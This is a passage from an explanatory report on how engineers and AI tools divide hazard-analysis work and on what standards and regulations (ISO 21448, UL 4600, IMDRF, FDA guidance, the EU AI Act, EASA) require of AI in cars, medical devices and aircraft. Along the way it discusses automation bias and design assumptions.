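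The model assigns numbers to four effects on a person reviewing an AI draft. The draft's framing leaves 80% of the possible hazards easy to think of. Checking the draft takes 70% of the reviewer's effort, leaving 30% to look for new hazards. The reviewer keeps 70% of the findings that the draft does not support, similar to the retention rate in the earlier example of an engineer and a specialist. Managers cut the review time by 40% because they see how fast the AI is. Multiplying 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 leaves the reviewer with about 10% of the usual ability to find hazards.

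Suppose a person working alone would find 85% of hazards and the AI finds 65%. If the person instead reviews the AI's work, they find about 9% of the 35% that the AI missed, which adds 3 percentage points. Together they find 68%, far fewer than the person would have found alone.

Siddique makes clear that all of these numbers are illustrative estimates. Nobody has measured them in safety engineering, and multiplying them is a further assumption. Siddique uses them to compare four ways of dividing the work. The published figures cut time by 40% only for the person reviewing a draft. The last column below uses the same formulas but applies that cut to everyone.

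| Arrangement | Published estimate of hazards found | If everyone has 40% less time |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency: AI writes a draft, one person reviews it | 68% | 68% |
| Independent analysis: three people and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% | 85% |
| Tool augmentation: a person does the analysis, the AI helps with formatting and references | 84% | 50% |
| Human-initiated exploration: a person does the analysis, then asks the AI what is missing | 90% | 67% |

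With less time, doing the analysis first loses its advantage over reviewing a draft. A rushed person without AI would find only 51%, so even reviewing a draft would be an improvement. The model is therefore at least as strong an argument for giving people enough time for their own analysis as for any order of work.

Independent analysis also benefits from having three people. Replacing one reviewer with three would raise the share of hazards found under serial dependency from 68% to 73%. By the same formula, the three independent analysts would find almost 88% without the AI, so the AI adds less than a fifth of a percentage point. The formula gives 84% for one analyst and the AI, but 85% for that analyst alone. Combining two lists cannot remove a hazard from either, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

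Siddique also states that reviewing an AI's draft does no harm if the AI finds at least 74% of hazards, but the paper's own formula gives a threshold of about 84%. A company that relied on the lower figure could adopt a tool that made its analyses worse.

The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. In experiments, doctors deferred less to an AI when they made their own decision before seeing its answer. A team can follow the same order by having everyone list hazards, as in a premortem, before anyone opens the AI's draft.

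A team also has to decide which tasks to give to the AI. Tan proposes deciding this separately for each piece of work and setting in advance what evidence the output needs. In Tan's demonstration, on the design of part of an aircraft wing, an AI-written program for the part's shape passed all 23 automatic checks. Some later stress calculations also gave favourable results, but the evidence that they were precise enough fell short of the standard set beforehand. The procedure therefore sent them to an engineer for judgement instead of recording a pass. The demonstration covered only one project, which Tan controlled, and automatic checks can confirm only requirements that somebody has written down.

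Siddique calls for experiments in which safety engineers analyse hazards under each of the four arrangements. Each arrangement would need the same number of people and hours. Adding a group that works without AI would show whether the AI helps. Including nurses or other domain experts in half of the teams would also test the case for mixed teams.

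## Standards, regulation and expert panels: what they require and on what basis

Standards bodies and regulators could not wait for such experiments, because manufacturers were already putting AI into cars and hospitals. Committees of engineers, doctors and officials have written down what they think a careful manufacturer should do. Their documents are good evidence of what experts believe, but weaker evidence that following the advice prevents accidents.

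The documents differ in legal force. A law binds everyone it covers. Guidance describes what a regulator expects, but manufacturers can usually propose another way of meeting the law. A standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it.

### Self-driving cars

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera dazzled by low sun, a function whose designers left something out, or misuse they could reasonably have foreseen. The Uber crash in Tempe was largely this kind of accident. A failed camera falls under an older standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to test the conditions they know can trigger dangerous behaviour and to search for others.

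Philip Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, an American standard that requires a safety case for autonomous products. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by a National Academies panel advising the US government, cites the standard as a good example because it requires evidence and reasoning to support every safety claim. The standard also requires safety performance indicators for the claims and assumptions in the safety case. For a robotaxi company that relies on remote staff, an obvious indicator would be how long cars wait for an answer.

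UL 4600 does not set a maximum crash rate or a required number of test miles. Two companies could both follow it and make very different claims about how safe their cars are, so a reader still has to examine each company's argument. Neither standard is itself a law.

### Medical devices

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a group in which national regulators agree on common approaches. Its *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) sets out ten principles. The first is that developers should understand the device's purpose and use "multi-disciplinary expertise" throughout its life. According to the document, this expertise brings insight into the setting and "enhances the safety and effectiveness of the device".

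The principle does not list any disciplines. The maker of a sepsis alarm could reasonably claim to have followed it after consulting a programmer, a statistician and a professor of medicine, without speaking to anyone who would receive its alerts.

Under the more demanding seventh principle, developers should assess how people and the AI perform together in the intended setting, rather than the device alone, and consider users' skills, over-reliance and foreseeable misuse. Under the tenth, devices should be monitored after release. The principles are not binding. IMDRF describes them as a call to action for standards bodies and regulators, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says they can inform good practice.

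The FDA's 2016 human factors guidance recommends that manufacturers watch at least 15 representative users from each distinct user group perform, under realistic conditions, the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm. The guidance is non-binding, but a manufacturer who doesn't follow it will have to persuade the FDA some other way.

Fifteen people are enough to reveal common problems. If one user in ten would make a certain mistake, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 makes it. If one in 50 would, the chance falls to 26%. A short test also cannot show what happens after nurses have worked with an alarm for several months.

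IMDRF acknowledges this last difficulty in a newer draft on managing medical AI throughout its life, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). In March 2026, it agreed to release the draft for 90 days of public consultation (IMDRF, 2026). The draft warns that risks such as automation bias, alert fatigue and the gradual loss of clinical knowledge "may not be detectible in testing or early use". It suggests that manufacturers ask whether a set of fixed rules would work better than AI, and that clinicians help choose a model's inputs, label its data and look for bias. The draft states that it is neither regulation nor guidance.

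### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most legal force of these documents, but its main safety duties do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems and fall mostly on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The Act calls the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, the deployer.

- **Risk management.** Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the amended text on the Commission's website, providers must identify foreseeable risks, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and keep reviewing them while the system is in use. They must test the system before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. They must also give "due consideration" to the knowledge and training they can expect users to have, and to the "presumable context" of use.
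- **Instructions for use.** The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or create a risk.
- **Human oversight.** The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that people can effectively oversee. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, and to "remain aware" of automation bias.

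The duties do not require providers to test their assumptions about users. The maker of the sepsis alarm must consider what nurses know and where they work, but testing in real conditions is optional. The maker must also warn hospitals about foreseeable circumstances that make the alarm less accurate, such as staff entering readings late. Any ward nurse could foresee this problem, but a maker who never asked a nurse might leave it out in good faith.

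Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, if an alarm depends on having another doctor on the night shift, the provider can tell the hospital this, but the hospital has to arrange the staffing.

Other parts of the Act require providers to record the assumptions behind their main design choices in the technical documentation, and to consider what their data are supposed to represent. Providers must also collect information on how the system performs after sale. These requirements come fairly close to an assumption register, although the Act does not require an owner, a warning sign and a planned response for each entry.

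*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause automation bias, and questions whether making people aware of the bias is enough. The experiments on doctors support that doubt, since planted errors misled even physicians trained in AI. If a provider only adds a warning to the manual and a slide to the training, users might rely on the system as much as before.

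The Act says little about who should do this work. Recital 65 says providers should explain their choices of safeguards and, "when relevant", involve experts and outsiders, but recitals are explanatory and create no duties of their own. The same recital says foreseeable misuse includes whatever results from "readily predictable human behaviour", which would surely cover an operator looking at a phone in a self-driving car.

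### Why the duties are late

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including many medical devices. Those safety laws continue to apply in the meantime.

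The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act, so companies wanted to see the standards first. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers should manage quality, and the rest were still in development.

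Many systems will remain exempt even after these dates. A provider that has put at least one unit of a model on the market before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The exemption is understandable, since redesigning every existing product would be expensive. But a design assumption can become false even when the design stays the same. Waymo assumed that remote staff would answer promptly, and this stopped being true when its fleet grew. A rule triggered by design changes would miss such a case.

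The 2026 amendments also relaxed a duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Providers and deployers now have to support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. Until that requirement takes effect, a provider that assumes its users are trained may find that nobody is checking whether they are, as the designers of TCAS did.

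### Aircraft and machinery

The high-risk articles do not apply directly to aircraft. The European Union regulation instead requires the Commission to take them into account when it writes aviation rules. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to a similar arrangement, under which the Commission must write the AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks companies to define the conditions in which a machine learning system will operate, record its operational limitations and assumptions, and show that the training data cover those conditions. The guidance also includes human factors objectives, more of which apply when a pilot and an AI system share tasks. In November 2025, EASA published for consultation its first formal proposals based on this work. In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI describes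 principles and planned work but does not itself impose requirements on manufacturers.

The European guidance would have been relevant to the Warsaw landing, because "the shock absorbers compress soon after touchdown" is an assumption about operating conditions. But someone would still have had to recognize that assumption in order to document it.

### Assumptions that nobody can test in advance

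According to the National Academies' panel, a machine learning system used in the open world needs to recognise when it meets something new. Developers can test this by leaving some kinds of object out of training and checking whether the system flags them as unfamiliar. The result is valid only if those objects are typical of the new things the system will meet later. The panel concludes that nobody can check this before the system is in use, so better paperwork cannot solve the problem.

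The difficulty is that a neural network trained to tell cars from lorries learns only the features that help it do so. If a new kind of vehicle differs in some other way, the network may be unable to represent the difference and will confidently classify the vehicle as a car. The panel therefore recommends a continuous cycle in which developers detect new situations, collect data on them and retrain the system. This monitoring is the first real test of assumptions about what the network can recognise.

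The panel also wants a separate team to verify the system, using its own data. It suggests having several teams write the requirements independently, and treats good agreement among them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. This is sensible, but models of why separately written programs fail together suggest that teams may also agree because they missed the same things. In the earlier worked example, two engineers both missed 64% of the hazards that concerned users, so their lists would agree about all of those hazards. Agreement between an engineer's list and a nurse's would be better evidence of validity.

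The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records what speakers said at a 2024 workshop, and the opinions are theirs rather than the Academies' conclusions. Several gave examples of assumptions that only somebody familiar with the work would question. Tara Behrend, a psychologist, described surgical students who trained with an AI system and behaved unnaturally because they feared it would record their mistakes. Cristina Banks described a call centre that automated its easy calls. The designers presumably expected this to lighten the work, but the staff lost their only breaks between difficult callers and became more stressed.

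Missy Cummings, who had argued for multidisciplinary teams in 2023, warned the workshop against assuming that a system built for one setting will work in another. Her example was the robotaxi company Cruise, which expanded in San Francisco without training its cars enough on articulated buses. A local bus driver could have told the company that its cars would encounter these buses.

Other speakers doubted that putting the right people on a team is enough. Melissa Valentine described an interdisciplinary team in which the data scientists who worked most closely with users had less authority than their colleagues and had to give up practices they thought important. Amy Edmondson listed reasons why people keep quiet about safety, including hierarchy and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. Monitoring has a similar weakness because, as Banks pointed out, staff may stop reporting accidents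 if their organisation rewards them for having none.

### How the documents compare

| | Must or should assumptions be stated? | How are they tested? | Are they checked in service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Operating conditions, known limits and foreseeable misuse | Known dangerous conditions, plus a search for unknown ones | Yes |
| UL 4600 | Yes, in the safety case | Evidence for each claim | Yes, with indicators |
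| IMDRF principles | Decisions and reasons, without naming assumptions | People and AI assessed together | Yes, in proportion to risk |
| FDA human factors guidance | Intended users, uses and surroundings | Representative users perform critical tasks | Not its main subject |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the technical documentation | Tests before sale; real conditions optional | Yes, from 2027 or 2028 |

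Many documents now recommend monitoring a system in service, but fewer clearly require a company to monitor each design assumption. A hospital could track an alarm's accuracy every month, as the IMDRF principles suggest, and never measure how soon nurses open the alerts, even if the design assumes they do so promptly.

The most specific lists of professions come from aviation, in the advisory circular that accompanied the FAA's 2024 rule on aircraft systems and in GAMA's voluntary method. The IMDRF principles and the AI Act's three articles don't name any professions. A general law cannot easily list them, because the expertise needed depends on the system, such as a nurse's for a sepsis alarm or a miner's for a mining robot. The law could still require each provider to say whose knowledge its system depends on and how the provider obtained that knowledge.

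### Evidence behind the requirements

The IMDRF principles list ten references, all to other IMDRF documents, and cite no study showing that multidisciplinary expertise makes a device safer. Such expertise may well help, and principles of this length are not meant to review research. But they also do not specify how many disciplines a manufacturer should involve, or at what stage.

Agreement among the documents adds less support than it seems to, because they largely repeat the same judgement. *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) reports that the ten principles are practically identical to a list that the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published in 2021. The 2026 draft builds on the same ten.

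Expert judgement can still be right long before anyone runs an experiment, as the FAA human factors team's 1996 warning about secondary alerts shows. Requirements based on experience are a reasonable starting point when the alternative is none, provided regulators revise them as results come in. The FDA's advice to watch representative users has better support than most because it relies on observing the actual product rather than on a general theory about teams.

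Compliance can also replace judgement. One of Boeing's assumptions about pilots came almost word for word from an FAA guide, which may have made it seem settled. A harmonised standard could have the same effect on a provider in Europe, since following it brings a legal presumption of conformity whether or not the standard fits that provider's users. Developers already tend to see documentation as extra work, and audits of published model cards found many that were empty or vague. Requiring more documents could produce more that are empty or vague.

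On the other hand, a rule can help the person whom a team would otherwise overrule. If a human factors specialist says that nurses will stop answering an alarm, a project leader with a deadline can reject that as an opinion. If the rules require measurements of nurses' response times, the leader has to produce them or explain why there are none. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. The wording of the rule probably matters a good deal, because a company would have to send somebody to the ward to time nurses' responses but could satisfy a duty to "consider" its users without going there.
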